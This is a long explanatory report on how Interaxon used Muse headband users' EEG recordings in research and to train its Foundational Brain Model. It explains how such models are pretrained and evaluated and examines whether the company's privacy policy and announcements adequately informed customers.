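Older users, especially women, had less power in the slow rhythms and more in the fast ones. The alpha rhythm also slowed gradually with age. At the electrodes behind the ears, its peak frequency during meditation fell by about 0.9 Hz over 50 years in men and by at least 1.2 Hz in women. Women had slightly higher total power than men at all four electrodes during the thinking task and at three of them during meditation.

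People of the same age differed from one another much more than the group averages differed between ages, so no one could use the findings to guess a particular user's age with much confidence. The findings agree with several earlier laboratory studies, which suggests that recordings from a consumer headband can be good enough for research if there are enough of them.

Banville and colleagues then estimated individuals' ages. Their software was off by 7.6 years on average when it used a night of sleep, compared with 11.4 years for always guessing the group's median age. With meditation sessions, the average error was 9.3 years, compared with 12.1 for guessing the median. The most useful single feature was the signal's power in the sleep-spindle range during N2.

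The paper's abstract gives a total of more than 5,200 people, but some are in more than one dataset and were counted twice. The corrected total is about 5,080. Their recordings add up to roughly 13,000 hours, about a quarter of the amount Interaxon used to train its AI model. There is no evidence on whether the same recordings were used for both the study and the model. The research team included people at Inria, a French computing institute, and the drug company Roche. Other researchers can get the recordings only under a formal agreement with Interaxon.

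The two studies describe consent differently. Hashemi and colleagues used data from people who had opted into a research programme in the app. Banville and colleagues rely on the July 2020 privacy policy, which users agreed to when they used the headband. In the researchers' view, this ensured informed consent to scientific research. The app may still have had a separate research setting in 2020 that Banville and colleagues do not mention. If it did not, Interaxon had stopped asking users about research separately and included it in the general terms of use. People are far less likely to notice a clause in a privacy policy than a question on the screen, and agreement to scientific research does not obviously cover training a commercial AI model.

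The January 2021 press release featured work on self-supervised learning by Hubert Banville, the later study's first author. Muse's *Interpreting Brain Data Is Hard. Here’s How Machine Learning Could Help* describes him as a doctoral student at Inria and a researcher at Interaxon. The company now advertises more than 200 peer-reviewed studies that feature Muse. That number doesn't show how often researchers have used customers' recordings, because in many such studies, including the comparison with a sleep laboratory in Ottawa, the researchers recruited their own volunteers.

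### Studies inside the app

More recently, Interaxon has opened its user base to outside researchers. Four of its staff, including Aimone and the chief executive, Jean-Michel Fournier, described the arrangement in a talk hosted by Microsoft Research. The talk is undated but probably took place in 2025, because its abstract describes the headband with fNIRS as newly released.

*Neural Representation Learning in the Wild*, by Abou Jaoude, Aimone and colleagues, says the headband's popularity has made it possible to collect a great deal of brain data outside the laboratory, during everyday activities. Researchers anywhere can run large studies through what the company calls a citizen science platform. They can measure the brain's response to a sound or image, use the participant's EEG to change an experiment while it is running, and collect questionnaires. The speakers also call large and varied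 datasets critical for developing self-supervised learning. Interaxon was therefore openly telling researchers that ordinary use of its product supplied data for AI.

The training method described, participant-level contrastive learning, typically compares recordings by whether they come from the same person, so the identifier that links a customer's sessions would be useful for building the model as well as for running the app.

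Customers can sign up for studies through Muse Labs, a programme mentioned in the company's profile on Built In Vancouver, a jobs site. For example, in August 2026 *Inside the Intuitive Mind* (Aroa, 2026) invited Muse owners to take part in a study by the Institute of Noetic Sciences, which investigates intuition and mediumship. Participants find the study in the app under "Test Your Intuition". They spend 7 minutes on an intuitive task, 7 on a survey about their personality and experiences, and 15 on the main experiment, all at home with the headband. People without a headband can buy one at a discount.

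People who join such a study have at least deliberately chosen to take part, and can see which organisation is running it. They also describe their own personality in the survey, which adds information to their EEG that a night's sleep would not provide.

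## How the recordings train a brain foundation model

A brain foundation model first learns from EEG that no expert has labelled. In this stage, called pretraining, software hides parts of a recording and the model predicts what is missing. Developers then adapt the model to a task such as sleep staging, which requires a much smaller set of labelled overnight recordings.

Interaxon has disclosed little about how it trained its Foundational Brain Model (FBM). This section describes the method behind models that other groups published, mainly in 2025 and 2026, and the FBM may work differently.

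### Pretraining step by step

*EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 EEG models and found that most learn by recovering missing parts of the signal.

Developers start by cleaning the recordings. They throw out sessions with too much noise or a disconnected electrode, filter out slow drifts and the 50 or 60 Hz hum of mains electricity, and bring everything to the same number of readings per second. Half of the studies use 200 readings a second and about a third use 250 or 256, so Muse's 256 would need little or no conversion. Many developers then rescale each channel:

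rescaled reading = (reading − channel average) / channel standard deviation

Every channel now has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the recording of a person whose thick skull weakens the signal no longer looks very different from everyone else's. Some developers calculate these values over a short stretch and others over a whole session. The choice matters for sleep because rescaling each 30-second epoch separately would shrink the large waves of deep sleep to the size of the waves in other stages.

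Next, the software cuts each channel into short pieces called patches. Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026), in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, used one-second patches. At 200 readings a second, a 30-second epoch from Muse's four channels would become 120 patches of 200 readings each, and 50,000 hours would become 720 million patches.

The software hides some of these patches at random. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues hid 75% of them, while *SpecBraM* (2026) hid only about 30%. At 75%, the model would receive 30 of the 120 patches in an epoch and predict the other 90.

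A transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, makes the predictions. About 84% of the models in the review use one. For each patch, the transformer calculates how much weight to give every other patch and combines their information accordingly. To predict a hidden second from the electrode on the left of the forehead, it can use the seconds before and after at that electrode and the same second at the other three. If those contain large slow waves, the hidden second probably does too.

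The software then compares the predictions with the readings it had hidden:

error = sum of (hidden reading − predicted reading)², over every reading in every hidden patch

Suppose three hidden readings are 1.2, 0.8 and −0.1, and the model predicts 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. The differences are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, and their squares add up to 0.21. Predicting zero every time would give 2.09.

Only hidden patches count towards the error because, as *DeeperBrain* (2026) explains, a model could otherwise lower its error by copying the visible ones. Squaring makes one large miss add more to the error than many small ones. This is a drawback for EEG because a jaw clench or a shifting electrode can produce huge voltages, so some developers use a version of the error that penalises large misses less.

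Finally, the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The main SpecBraM model has 51.3 million of them. For each weight, the software calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error / change in weight)

The weights start random, so the first predictions are useless. They improve as the software repeats these steps across the whole collection. A small model that Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained on hospital recordings eventually had about 66% less squared error than predicting zero every time would. No expert had to describe the recordings, because the hidden readings were the right answers.

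### Adapting the model to sleep staging

Developers want the numbers that the transformer calculates from a stretch of EEG on the way to its prediction, called a representation. The filled-in patches themselves are usually of little use. Ideally, two epochs with similar brain activity have similar representations even if their individual voltages are very different.

For sleep staging, developers replace the part of the model that produces voltages with a small classifier. The classifier takes the model's representation of an epoch and calculates a probability for each of the five stages. During training, technologists' labels serve as the right answers. Developers can freeze the pretrained weights and train only the classifier, or adjust all the weights, which is called fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 13 datasets and found that training the classifier alone was often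 not enough.

The 126 labelled nights that trained Interaxon's sleep classifier would contain about 121,000 epochs at eight hours a night, compared with 6 million in 50,000 hours of EEG. Interaxon published the classifier in 2023, and Muse mentions neither pretraining nor the FBM in its account of how the classifier was developed. The classifier reached a kappa of about 0.78 on the test nights, so Interaxon could apparently produce good sleep charts from a modest number of labelled nights.

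Pretraining can help even when the labelled data come from different sensors. *Getting More from Less* (2025) describes a transformer pretrained on public EEG recordings and then fine-tuned to identify sleep stages from pulse and breathing signals. The transformer was 76.6% accurate, compared with 67.6% for a model trained on the pulse and breathing signals alone.

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues ran a stricter test of what pretraining contributes. They compared each of 23 published configurations of EEG models with a copy whose weights were still random. On sleep staging, the pretrained models had an average kappa of 0.43 and the random copies 0.27. Pretraining also clearly improved results on clinical tasks, but it helped little or not at all with decoding imagined movements or the brain's responses to particular events.

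That is a real improvement for sleep, but two other results make it less impressive. EEGNet, a compact network that learned from the labelled epochs with no pretraining at all, reached 0.53. And when the researchers gave both sets of models some standard measurements, such as the power at each frequency, the advantage of the pretrained weights fell below 0.01. (These kappas are not comparable with Muse's 0.76 in the Ottawa laboratory. The researchers kept the models frozen and used at most 6,000 stretches of EEG from each dataset.)

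An experiment with scrambled EEG helps to explain why so little of the advantage remained. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues altered recordings to preserve the power at each frequency and the relationships between channels, but destroy the shapes and timing of individual waves. A model pretrained on the scrambled recordings did as well on later tasks as one pretrained on the originals, with average kappas of 0.349 and 0.347, respectively. Without pretraining, the average kappa was 0.146.

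Predicting hidden patches therefore seems to teach a model mainly about frequencies and how the channels vary together. This is useful for sleep staging, where strong delta waves mark deep sleep, but ordinary software can measure delta waves directly. SpecBraM's results fit this explanation. On a set of labelled sleep recordings, a model trained to predict the power of hidden patches did better than models trained to predict their exact waveforms.

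There is little evidence from Muse recordings themselves. *BrainCodes* (2026) tests several EEG models on two tasks with the four-channel headband, neither of which involved sleep. On imagined movements, the BrainCodes model averaged 58.9% accuracy across the categories, against 50.8% for its best competitor. On a task about mental states, the leading models effectively tied. The same researchers also tested sleep staging with electrodes in the ear, which is closer to what Muse does at night. BrainCodes reached 52.5% there and the next best model 41.8%, so the choice of model can matter considerably on unusual hardware.

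The FBM could do better than any of these, since it was trained on recordings from the same kind of headband that customers wear. Interaxon would need to publish tests to show this.

### What Interaxon has disclosed about the FBM

Muse introduced the FBM in March 2025 along with the Athena headband. At that point its main job was to personalise neurofeedback.

In June, Muse made broader claims about the FBM. It described the model as a transformer that could group people by brain patterns that might reflect early cognitive decline, and detect anomalies that might indicate a developing neurological problem. Muse said the FBM could also interpret brain states in real time from EEG, fNIRS and blood oxygen. The release mentions "translation layers" that connect the FBM to generative AI systems. The AI Coach presumably uses these layers to turn a night's EEG into written advice.

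By October, Muse was presenting the FBM as the basis of every new sleep feature, including a nap timer. Muse launched the deep-sleep sounds in February 2026 as Deep Sleep Boost. In its release, the company credits "AI-driven neural signal models" and does not name the FBM. The feature may well use a smaller model, because the sounds have to coincide with slow waves that last only about a second, and sending the signal to a server would add a delay.

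The February release is also the only one of the four with measured results for a feature. Beta testers had about 42% more trains of slow waves (unbroken runs of them) per minute of deep sleep, and the trains were about 24% longer. Muse also advertises 76% more slow waves within trains, but that figure is the product of the other two (1.42 × 1.24 = 1.76), so it adds no further evidence. The release does not give the number of testers or explain what Muse compared them with, and it has no results on whether they felt better or remembered more the next day. For memory, Muse relies on an earlier trial by other researchers, in which well-timed sounds improved overnight retention by about 20%.

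None of these releases gives the number of weights in the FBM, the task it learned from, the mix of sleep and meditation in its training data, or its scores on recordings it had not learned from. The June release claims that the FBM stages sleep as well as expert scorers do, but gives no figure. The independent Ottawa study reported good results, but according to Muse, the study tested the sleep-staging algorithm from 2023, so those results are not evidence about the FBM.

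The closest thing to a description of the training is the talk by Abou Jaoude and colleagues, who work at Interaxon. They used transformers with participant-level contrastive learning, though the abstract doesn't name the FBM. In contrastive learning, a model compares recordings and does not have to fill in gaps. Liu and colleagues give the usual form of the error, which looks like this for a single recording:

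error = −log [ e^(similarity to its match) / (e^(similarity to its match) + sum of e^(similarity to each non-match)) ]

At the participant level, the match would normally be another recording from the same person, and the non-matches would be recordings from other people. If a recording is equally similar to its match and to three non-matches, the error is −log(1/4), or about 1.39. If its similarity is 2 to the match and 0 to each non-match, the error falls to about 0.34. Training to reduce this error therefore favors representations in which each person's recordings resemble one another and differ from everyone else's.

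If Interaxon trained the FBM this way, the model would have learned what distinguishes each person's EEG, which is relevant to whether the recordings are anonymous.

### Which training figures fit together

Muse's releases give two very different amounts of training data, and *Science* has a third.

| Date | Source | Amount | In hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Muse | Over 80,000 sessions | About 83,000, at the collection's average session length |
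| June 2025 | Muse | Over 1 billion minutes from more than 16 million sessions | About 16.7 million |
| October 2025 | Muse | Over 1 billion minutes from "millions of sessions" | About 16.7 million |
| November 2026 | *Science*, as Bradbury reports it | About 50,000 hours | About 50,000 |

The average session in the whole collection lasts 62.5 minutes (1 billion minutes divided by 16 million sessions). At that length, 80,000 sessions would total about 83,000 hours. This is the same order of magnitude as the figure in *Science*, so the two figures could easily describe the same training set, but this is an inference because Interaxon has not published a breakdown.

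At least two things could explain the gap. Interaxon may have counted the sessions before cleaning the data and the hours afterwards, which would mean it discarded about 40% of the recording time. That would be unsurprising for home EEG, since an earlier study of Muse users rejected 47% of sessions. Or the training set may have had a larger share of short meditations than the collection as a whole. The 80,000 sessions would have to average 37.5 minutes to total 50,000 hours. A mix of about 5,000 nights of 7.6 hours and 75,000 meditations of 10 minutes would give roughly that average.

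The billion minutes cannot describe the same training set, because it is more than 300 times as large. It is probably the size of the whole archive. The March release supports this, since it gives 80,000 sessions as the model's training data and a billion minutes as everything Muse had collected. In June the billion minutes was said to "underpin" the FBM, which could be true even if the model was trained on a small part of it. By October, Muse said outright that the FBM had been "trained on over 1 billion minutes of EEG". IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, had already reported this in the summer of 2025.

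Interaxon could have retrained the model on the entire archive between March and October 2025. If so, the 50,000 hours it acknowledged a year later would cover only a tiny part of the training, or only one of several models. It seems more likely that the press release was loosely worded.

The answer greatly affects how many customers' recordings were used to train the FBM. If it was trained on the whole archive, the recordings came from practically everyone who had used a Muse headband with the company's app. If it was trained on 80,000 sessions, those came from at most 80,000 people, or 16% of the 500,000 members Interaxon claims, and probably from far fewer because many people would have supplied more than one session.

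### Piramidal, ZUNA and other models

50,000 hours is a lot by the standards of published research. Among the models that Liu and colleagues reviewed, LaBraM was trained on 2,500 hours, CBraMod on 27,062 and REVE on 61,415. Most of these recordings have more channels than Muse's, so each hour contains more data.

Some medical projects are much larger. Mount Sinai's *New AI Model Analyzes Full Night of Sleep With High Accuracy* (2025) describes PFTSleep, a transformer for sleep staging. Its developers analysed 1,011,192 hours of sleep, or about 126,000 eight-hour nights, using signals from the brain, heart, breathing and movement.

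Piramidal's seizure detector was trained on even more data. 許 reports 4 million hours, which would be 80 times Interaxon's training set, though only about a quarter of Interaxon's archive. Piramidal built its system with a hospital for one medical task, while Interaxon offers the FBM as a general tool for sleep, meditation and research. Specialists can mark the seizures in hospital EEG, whereas Muse users' recordings have no such labels.

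The detector's 90% success rate is hard to interpret. 許 does not name the study behind it or give a rate of false alarms, and a system that raised the alarm all the time would catch every seizure. *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also cautions that impressive results in seizure prediction often come from old recordings at a single site and have not been confirmed on new patients at several hospitals. Piramidal's detector may do better, but the reported figure is not enough to tell.

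The San Francisco company Zyphra built ZUNA, a large brain foundation model, without customers' recordings. Warner, Mago and colleagues report in *ZUNA* that they collected about 2 million channel-hours of EEG from public sources. A channel-hour is one hour of recording from one electrode, so 50,000 hours from a four-channel headband amount to 200,000 channel-hours, a tenth of ZUNA's total. Interaxon's full archive would amount to about 67 million.

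ZUNA's product is the filled-in signal itself. The model has 380 million weights and divides each channel into eighth-of-a-second pieces. It also takes in each electrode's position on the head, so it can work with any arrangement of electrodes. Researchers can use it to remove noise, repair a channel that failed during a recording, or estimate the signal at a spot that had no electrode. When Warner and colleagues hid more than 75% of the channels, ZUNA filled them in better than the standard method on every dataset they tried.

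Zyphra suggests using ZUNA to upgrade recordings from consumer headsets with few electrodes. In principle, someone could use it to estimate a Muse wearer's EEG at the back of the head. But the result would be an educated guess based on other people's brain recordings, and could miss whatever was unusual about the wearer.

Zyphra eventually wants to turn thoughts into text, which ZUNA cannot do. It offers ZUNA for research only and has not validated it for medical use. Zyphra has released the model, so anyone can test how well it works, but outsiders can judge the FBM only by the features Interaxon builds on it.

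### Why companies value home recordings

EEG data is a bigger obstacle to building such models than computing power. According to Liu and colleagues, REVE's developers needed 260 hours, or about eleven days, on a single A100, a common AI chip. Research EEG datasets are usually small, and Warner and colleagues point out that they are spread across many institutions, which record EEG in different ways.

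A company that sells headbands avoids most of these problems. Its customers pay for the equipment, put it on themselves and record far more than a laboratory could afford to. They all use nearly the same electrodes in the same places, so developers don't have to reconcile dozens of different layouts. Chris Aimone, the Interaxon co-founder, told IEEE Spectrum that the company had gathered "an enormous pile of data", which the magazine calls critical for training a successful model. Aimone eventually wants a model that can identify brain patterns and how they differ between people, although he said Interaxon was "not doing that yet".

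Repeated recordings of the same person are especially valuable because a model can use them to separate what is normal for that person from what is changing. A sleep laboratory typically sees a person for a night or two, while some Muse customers have recorded themselves for months. MIT News reports that another company, Beacon Biosignals, developed an EEG headband for use at home and is also building a model from sleep recordings, to help diagnose and treat brain disorders.

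Home recordings are also noisy, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model that learns to reproduce exact waveforms may waste some of its capacity on noise. But the noise can also be useful in training, because a product for home use has to cope with loose electrodes and restless sleepers, and clean hospital recordings would be poor preparation for that.

A more serious weakness is that the recordings come without diagnoses. A model can detect unusual sleep in some people, but not whether they are ill. Linking the pattern to a disease would require additional recordings from people whose health is known.

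Even so, a company can use the same recordings repeatedly. In its June 2025 release, Muse promised that developers could fine-tune the FBM for cognitive decline, mental health and digital therapies "without costly new datasets". Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, makes the same point more critically in NEPC's *Code Acts in Education*, arguing that customers who buy the Athena pay for the headband and the subscription and also supply brain data that Muse can use in future products. Interaxon seems to agree that the data is valuable. According to a social media post reproduced by 許, the company told *Science* that brain data is "the most valuable part of the ...".

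But more data may bring diminishing returns. Language models improve steadily with size and data, but Yang and colleagues doubt that models trained on brain recordings will do the same, because the recordings vary so much from person to person and over time. Liu and colleagues found that larger EEG models were not necessarily better, and that specialised models with no pretraining remained competitive on many tasks. If they are right, Interaxon would gain less from training on the other 99.7% of its archive than its size suggests.

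### What users may gain

The most ambitious hope is to detect disease early from a night's sleep. HealthDay's *Multimodal sleep foundation model can predict risk for 130 conditions* reports on SleepFM, which learned from laboratory sleep recordings. SleepFM scored 0.85 on the C-index for predicting dementia, which means that if one of two people develops dementia sooner, the model gives that person the higher risk about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 0.81 for heart attack and 0.78 for stroke. SleepFM used the full set of polysomnography sensors, and a headband's four EEG channels may not be enough for similar results.

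EEG alone contains some information about health. *Sleep EEG foundation models reveal within-stage microstructure that improves health screening* (2026) pretrained transformers on 11,261 nights. This predicted body mass index, age, mood and cognition better than pretraining on the five sleep stages did. It made little difference for predicting the severity of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Pretraining may therefore be more useful for questions beyond sleep stages than for the staging itself. The findings also mean that a recording can reveal more about a person than their sleep report shows.

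Detecting sleep apnoea is probably the headband's most practical near-term use. The condition affects nearly a billion adults, and diagnosis often requires expensive tests in a clinic. Carleton University's *MUSE (Interaxon) project story* (2026) announces a study of whether the Athena can help detect it at home. The researchers plan to combine EEG with pulse, blood oxygen, movement and fNIRS. Blood oxygen falls when breathing stops, so it will probably be the most useful signal, and a good result would not necessarily show that a model of brain activity works.

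For now, customers mainly get the sleep features, and which ones they can use depends on their headband. The October 2025 release offered the AI Coach to paying subscribers with a Muse 2 or an Athena. The deep-sleep sounds come free with the Athena but do not work on older models, and Muse planned the alarm and nap timer for Athena subscribers only. Yet the FBM was already in use when the Athena went on sale in March 2025, so its original training data must have come almost entirely from earlier headbands. Many of the people who supplied it would have to spend about $475 on a new headband to use most of the features that Muse attributes to the model.

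## What Muse users were told, and when

Interaxon announced its Foundational Brain Model (FBM) in March 2025, but its privacy policy did not explicitly mention AI training until *Science* raised the matter, probably in 2026. During that time the company promoted the model in several press releases and an interview with IEEE Spectrum, so customers who followed technology news could have learned about the training.

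### The order of events

Bradbury and Tech Times UK both report that Interaxon trained the model, *Science* then questioned the company, chief marketing officer Nadia Kumentas agreed that users should know about the training, and Interaxon then revised the policy. Neither dates the questions or the revision, but a social media post of 8 November 2026 describes the revision as part of the *Science* report, so Interaxon must have made it by then.

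The investigation took about a year. If it ended with publication, it began around November 2025, after all of Muse's announcements that year about the FBM. The company's privacy policy therefore did not match its public announcements for eight to twenty months.

The best record of the earlier policy is *Safeguarding Brain Data*, a review of 30 companies that Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) wrote for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for the protection of brain data. Their link to Muse's policy contains a timestamp from 30 September 2023, so they probably read it around then.

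| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Genser and colleagues apparently consult Muse's policy |
| April 2024 | They publish their review, with quotations from the policy |
| March 2025 | Muse introduces the FBM and gives its training data as over 80,000 sessions |
| June 2025 | Muse presents over 1 billion minutes of recordings as the basis of the model |
| Summer 2025 | IEEE Spectrum reports on the model and its training data |
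| October 2025 | Muse announces new sleep features that use the model |
| Between about November 2025 and 8 November 2026 | *Science* questions Interaxon, Kumentas responds and Interaxon revises the policy |
| By 8 November 2026 | *Science* publishes its report |

Interaxon must have trained the first version of the FBM before March 2025, so the 2023 policy is probably close to the one in force during training, although the company could have changed some of the wording in between.

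Interaxon has collected recordings since 2014, so a model trained in 2024 could have used a recording from 2019. The customer would have made it under whatever policy applied at the time. Even a clear notice in 2024 would have come too late for someone who had already stopped using the headband.

### The policy before the change

Muse's policy was more informative than those of many competitors. Genser and colleagues found that only 13 of the 30 companies explicitly mentioned neural data, and Muse was one of them. Anyone who read the policy would have learned that Muse collected brainwave patterns, but would have had much more trouble working out what the company could do with them.

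| Subject | The policy that Genser and colleagues quote | Relevance to AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Brainwaves, heartbeat, movement, ultraviolet light, temperature, pressure and battery status | Customers could learn that Interaxon collected EEG |
| Personal information | Names, addresses, phone numbers "or other data that could reasonably be linked back to you" | EEG counts as personal only if someone could reasonably link it to the customer |
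| Retention | Interaxon deletes personal information after a period without a log-in, which can be as long as 10 years, or when the customer withdraws consent | Recordings from inactive customers could remain available for years |
| De-identified data | Interaxon "may continue to use" it after deleting personal information | Allows further use without naming a purpose |
| Research programme | Customers who join agree to let Interaxon share their de-identified data with outside researchers | Does not expressly cover a model that Interaxon trains itself |
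| Sale of the company | Interaxon can transfer personal information as an asset | A buyer could acquire the recordings and train its own models |
| Changes to the policy | Interaxon may email customers, depending on the circumstances | Customers had no promise of a message |

The policy set a maximum retention period of ten years, which is long for a consumer product. Someone who tried a headband in 2017 and then stopped using it could still have an account in 2026.

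Under Interaxon's policy, a customer could delete their account and still leave years of EEG recordings behind. The company promised to remove personal information, including backup copies, which could remain for up to 30 days. But it kept the right to continue using de-identified data, and it regards a recording without a name or email address as de-identified. Anyone who asks Interaxon for deletion may want to ask specifically about de-identified copies.

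### Whether the general wording covered the training

Bradbury, Tech Times UK and 許 all write only that Interaxon did not *explicitly* tell its users. This leaves open whether more general wording in the policy already gave the company permission.

The clause on de-identified data is the one most likely to cover AI training. Interaxon removed names and email addresses before training, and the clause doesn't limit what the company can do with data once it is de-identified. Read literally, it allows the company to train a model on the data.

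But the clause covers what happens after Interaxon deletes a customer's personal information. It lets the company "continue" to use data, which suggests that customers had already been told about that use elsewhere in the policy. It applies to recordings only if they can't reasonably be linked to a customer, which removing a name does not guarantee. Otherwise, the policy treats them as personal information.

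The research programme is a more likely source of permission. Customers who joined agreed to let Interaxon share their EEG for research into the brain and body, or for "improving products and/or delivering better experiences and services". The FBM partly fits these purposes. Muse says the model powers its sleep features, and an alarm that wakes people at a better time would be a better experience. Muse also promoted its technology to pharmaceutical and health technology companies, which fits the stated purposes less well.

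The programme was also voluntary, so it could not be a basis for training on recordings from customers who had never joined. And it concerned sharing recordings with outside researchers, whereas Interaxon used them to train its own model.

Interaxon could use the second problem as a defence. If the programme only governed sharing, customers who declined to join had refused to let outsiders see their EEG, but had not refused internal use by the company. This is a fair reading of the words, but very few customers would have thought of it. Someone who declines an invitation to contribute brain recordings to research will reasonably assume that their recordings will not be used for research.

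The accounts of the investigation describe the recordings only as those of Muse's users or customers, and do not mention the programme. Interaxon's position would be considerably better if it had trained the model only on recordings from people in the programme, because those people would at least have deliberately chosen to contribute their EEG.

In the company's earlier age-estimation study, researchers treated the July 2020 privacy policy as informed consent. Interaxon offered a voluntary research programme in 2014 and in its 2023 policy, so it probably offered a similar choice in 2020. If so, it was asking some customers for permission while treating the general policy as permission from everyone.

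Permission for scientific research would not obviously cover the FBM either. A study of how sleep changes with age produces a paper that anyone can read, while the FBM is a commercial product. The company learned a lot about EEG by building it, but a company could say that about almost any new product.

The phrase "improving products" is harder to dismiss. Most people would probably accept that a company improves a sleep tracker by studying sleep recordings, as Interaxon did for its 2023 classifier, and the FBM partly serves the same purpose. But the same training that improves a customer's sleep report also makes the model useful to a drug company, so Interaxon cannot do one without the other.

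Genser and colleagues raise a more basic problem with general wording. Privacy policies depend on notice and consent, which means a company tells people how it will use their data and then asks them to agree. People can look through their photographs before sharing them and leave some out, but they can't do this with an EEG, which may contain information they don't know exists. Later software may also extract more from a recording than was possible when the customer agreed to the policy.

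A general-purpose model is an unusually large change, because its developers intend to adapt it to tasks they have not yet chosen. A customer who accepted a vague phrase about research in 2020 could not realistically have anticipated such a model. This does not mean that a company has to ask for consent again every time it improves an algorithm.

The general wording gives Interaxon an argument that might have some legal merit, but it was clearly an inadequate way to tell customers about the training.

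### The announcements of 2025

Interaxon's best defence is what it disclosed about the FBM outside the policy. It promoted the model in press releases and discussed the data with IEEE Spectrum, and its staff told other researchers about their work on self-supervised learning.

The research use of Muse recordings had been public for much longer. ScienceBlog's *Mind reader*, an article about the 2016 McMaster University study that Interaxon took part in, described the headband as a consumer device that was also "generating valuable data for neuroscience research".

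All this, including Interaxon's press release about the training, is good evidence that the company was not trying to conceal it. The omission from the policy looks more like neglect, perhaps because the people who wrote the policy and those who promoted the model did not coordinate.

The announcements did much less to inform customers. In its June 2025 release, Muse described the training data as "real-world brain sessions" and gave the size of the collection, but never said that the sessions came from its customers. Most readers could have guessed, since no laboratory could record 16 million sessions. The release contained nothing about privacy, the removal of names, or how a customer could object.

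Customers would also have got a misleading idea of how much data was used. The October release described the whole billion minutes as training data, so a customer who believed it would have concluded that their own recordings were almost certainly in the model. If Interaxon used only the 50,000 hours it later acknowledged, those recordings probably were not included, although nobody outside the company can check.

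Timing is a bigger problem, because Muse had already trained the FBM when it introduced the model in March 2025. Even a customer who read the announcement that day could not have kept their earlier recordings out of it. The announcements could only have helped people avoid later training, and only if they had some way to refuse.

Finally, a company that issues a press release isn't contacting individual customers or asking them for anything. Someone who bought a headband in 2021 had no reason to check Muse's newsroom four years later for new uses of their sleep recordings. If press releases counted as notice, customers would have to read those of every company that holds their data.

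Few people read privacy policies either, so a sentence in the policy would have reached only a small minority of Muse's customers. But careful customers do check the policy, and journalists, regulators and groups such as the Neurorights Foundation check it on everyone else's behalf. *Science* found the omission by comparing what the company had put in writing with what it was doing.

From August 2023, Genser and colleagues contacted Interaxon and the 29 other companies in their review to ask for their latest policies, and wrote again to those that did not reply. Their April 2024 report recommended that companies tell customers exactly which neural data they collect and for which purposes. Muse launched the FBM eleven months later without making that change.

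The launch was an obvious opportunity to tell customers about the use of brain recordings to train AI. The model arrived with the Athena headband, which every buyer had to set up. A paragraph in the policy, or a question during set-up, would have reached them as they were deciding whether to trust the company with their EEG.

### Kumentas's answer

Tom's Hardware quotes the company's response to *Science* in English: "We agree users should be explicitly informed". 許 gives the same sentence in Chinese and attributes it to Kumentas.

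In the quoted sentence, Kumentas "agrees" with a general principle about what should happen, presumably one that *Science* had put to the company, and does not comment on whether Interaxon broke any promise or law. Tech Times UK goes further than the quote, reporting that Kumentas acknowledged customers *should have been* informed, which would be an admission about the past.

In practice the difference is small. Interaxon changed the policy after giving this answer, and it would not have needed to if the earlier text had already told users explicitly. Interaxon also can't easily argue that its press releases were enough, because they had been public for months when *Science* asked, and the company still agreed that users should be told explicitly.

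Kumentas was in a good position to know about the releases, having used one in June 2025 to describe brain activity as a "living, contextual language" that foundation models can learn. The company's marketing department therefore knew about the FBM and was promoting it well over a year before the *Science* report appeared.

### The revised policy

Bradbury paraphrases the new clause as saying that Interaxon uses de-identified data to train machine-learning models, while Tech Times UK's paraphrase is that it *could*. With Bradbury's wording, the policy would disclose a current practice rather than only reserve the right to it. Since Interaxon has acknowledged the training, that wording would be more honest.

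Either version fixes the omission that *Science* identified, because the policy now mentions AI training. The term "machine-learning models" is broad enough to cover the FBM, the sleep classifier and anything else Interaxon builds from the recordings.

Interaxon appears to have changed only what it tells customers. Both accounts describe a disclosure, and neither describes a new setting that lets customers agree or refuse. 許 reports that Emotiv moved to opt-in, but mentions only an updated policy for Interaxon. Bradbury advises customers to ask about opting out, which suggests that the new policy doesn't offer a simple way to do it.

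A notice is still of some use to people considering a purchase, who can read the clause and buy something else. It is much less useful to existing customers, who have already paid several hundred dollars for the headband and may have years of recordings on the company's servers. To refuse the new terms, they would have to give up the headband.

Tech Times UK points out that Interaxon had already finished training the model on customers' recordings when it updated the policy. Those customers can learn from the new clause what happened, but it came too late to give them a choice.

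Nearly all of Interaxon's archive lies outside the 50,000 hours and could still be available for training future models. Neither paraphrase of the clause distinguishes new recordings from old ones. If the clause covers both, Interaxon could train its next model on many times more data than it used for the first, and say that the policy had disclosed this use.

Companies usually justify this by treating continued use of a product as agreement to the new terms. Genser and colleagues criticise the practice because customers may not know that the terms have changed. The justification is even weaker for former customers. Someone who stopped wearing the headband in 2022 has no reason to read a policy from 2026, but under the older retention terms Interaxon could still have their recordings.

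A fairer arrangement would not be hard to design. Interaxon could apply the new clause only to recordings made after the change, and ask customers before using older ones. It would lose the recordings of people who refused or never replied, which could be a large part of the archive. Losing them would hurt the company, but it is hard to see why customers who never heard about the training should bear the burden instead.

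### How users found out

No email or in-app notice to existing users has come to light. Interaxon had not promised one in the policy that Genser and colleagues quote. It said it would post a new version of the policy and might also contact customers if circumstances called for it.

Genser and colleagues count ten companies in their review that did commit to contacting customers. They recommend an email or a message in the app, preferably before a change takes effect, so that people can stop using the product first. They consider it unrealistic to expect customers to keep rereading a policy for changes. That seems right, since a person would have to compare two versions of a long legal document to notice one new sentence about machine learning.

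Interaxon could have told customers about the AI training directly. It evidently had their email addresses, because it removed them from the recordings before training. It could also have asked a short question about AI training in the app, where it had offered customers the study of intuition.

Most customers who know about the training therefore probably learned of it from the press or social media in November 2026. Tom's Hardware covered the *Science* report on the 9th, and by the 13th Bradbury, Tech Times UK and 許 (in Chinese) had published detailed accounts. Customers who missed that week's coverage could easily still be unaware of the training.

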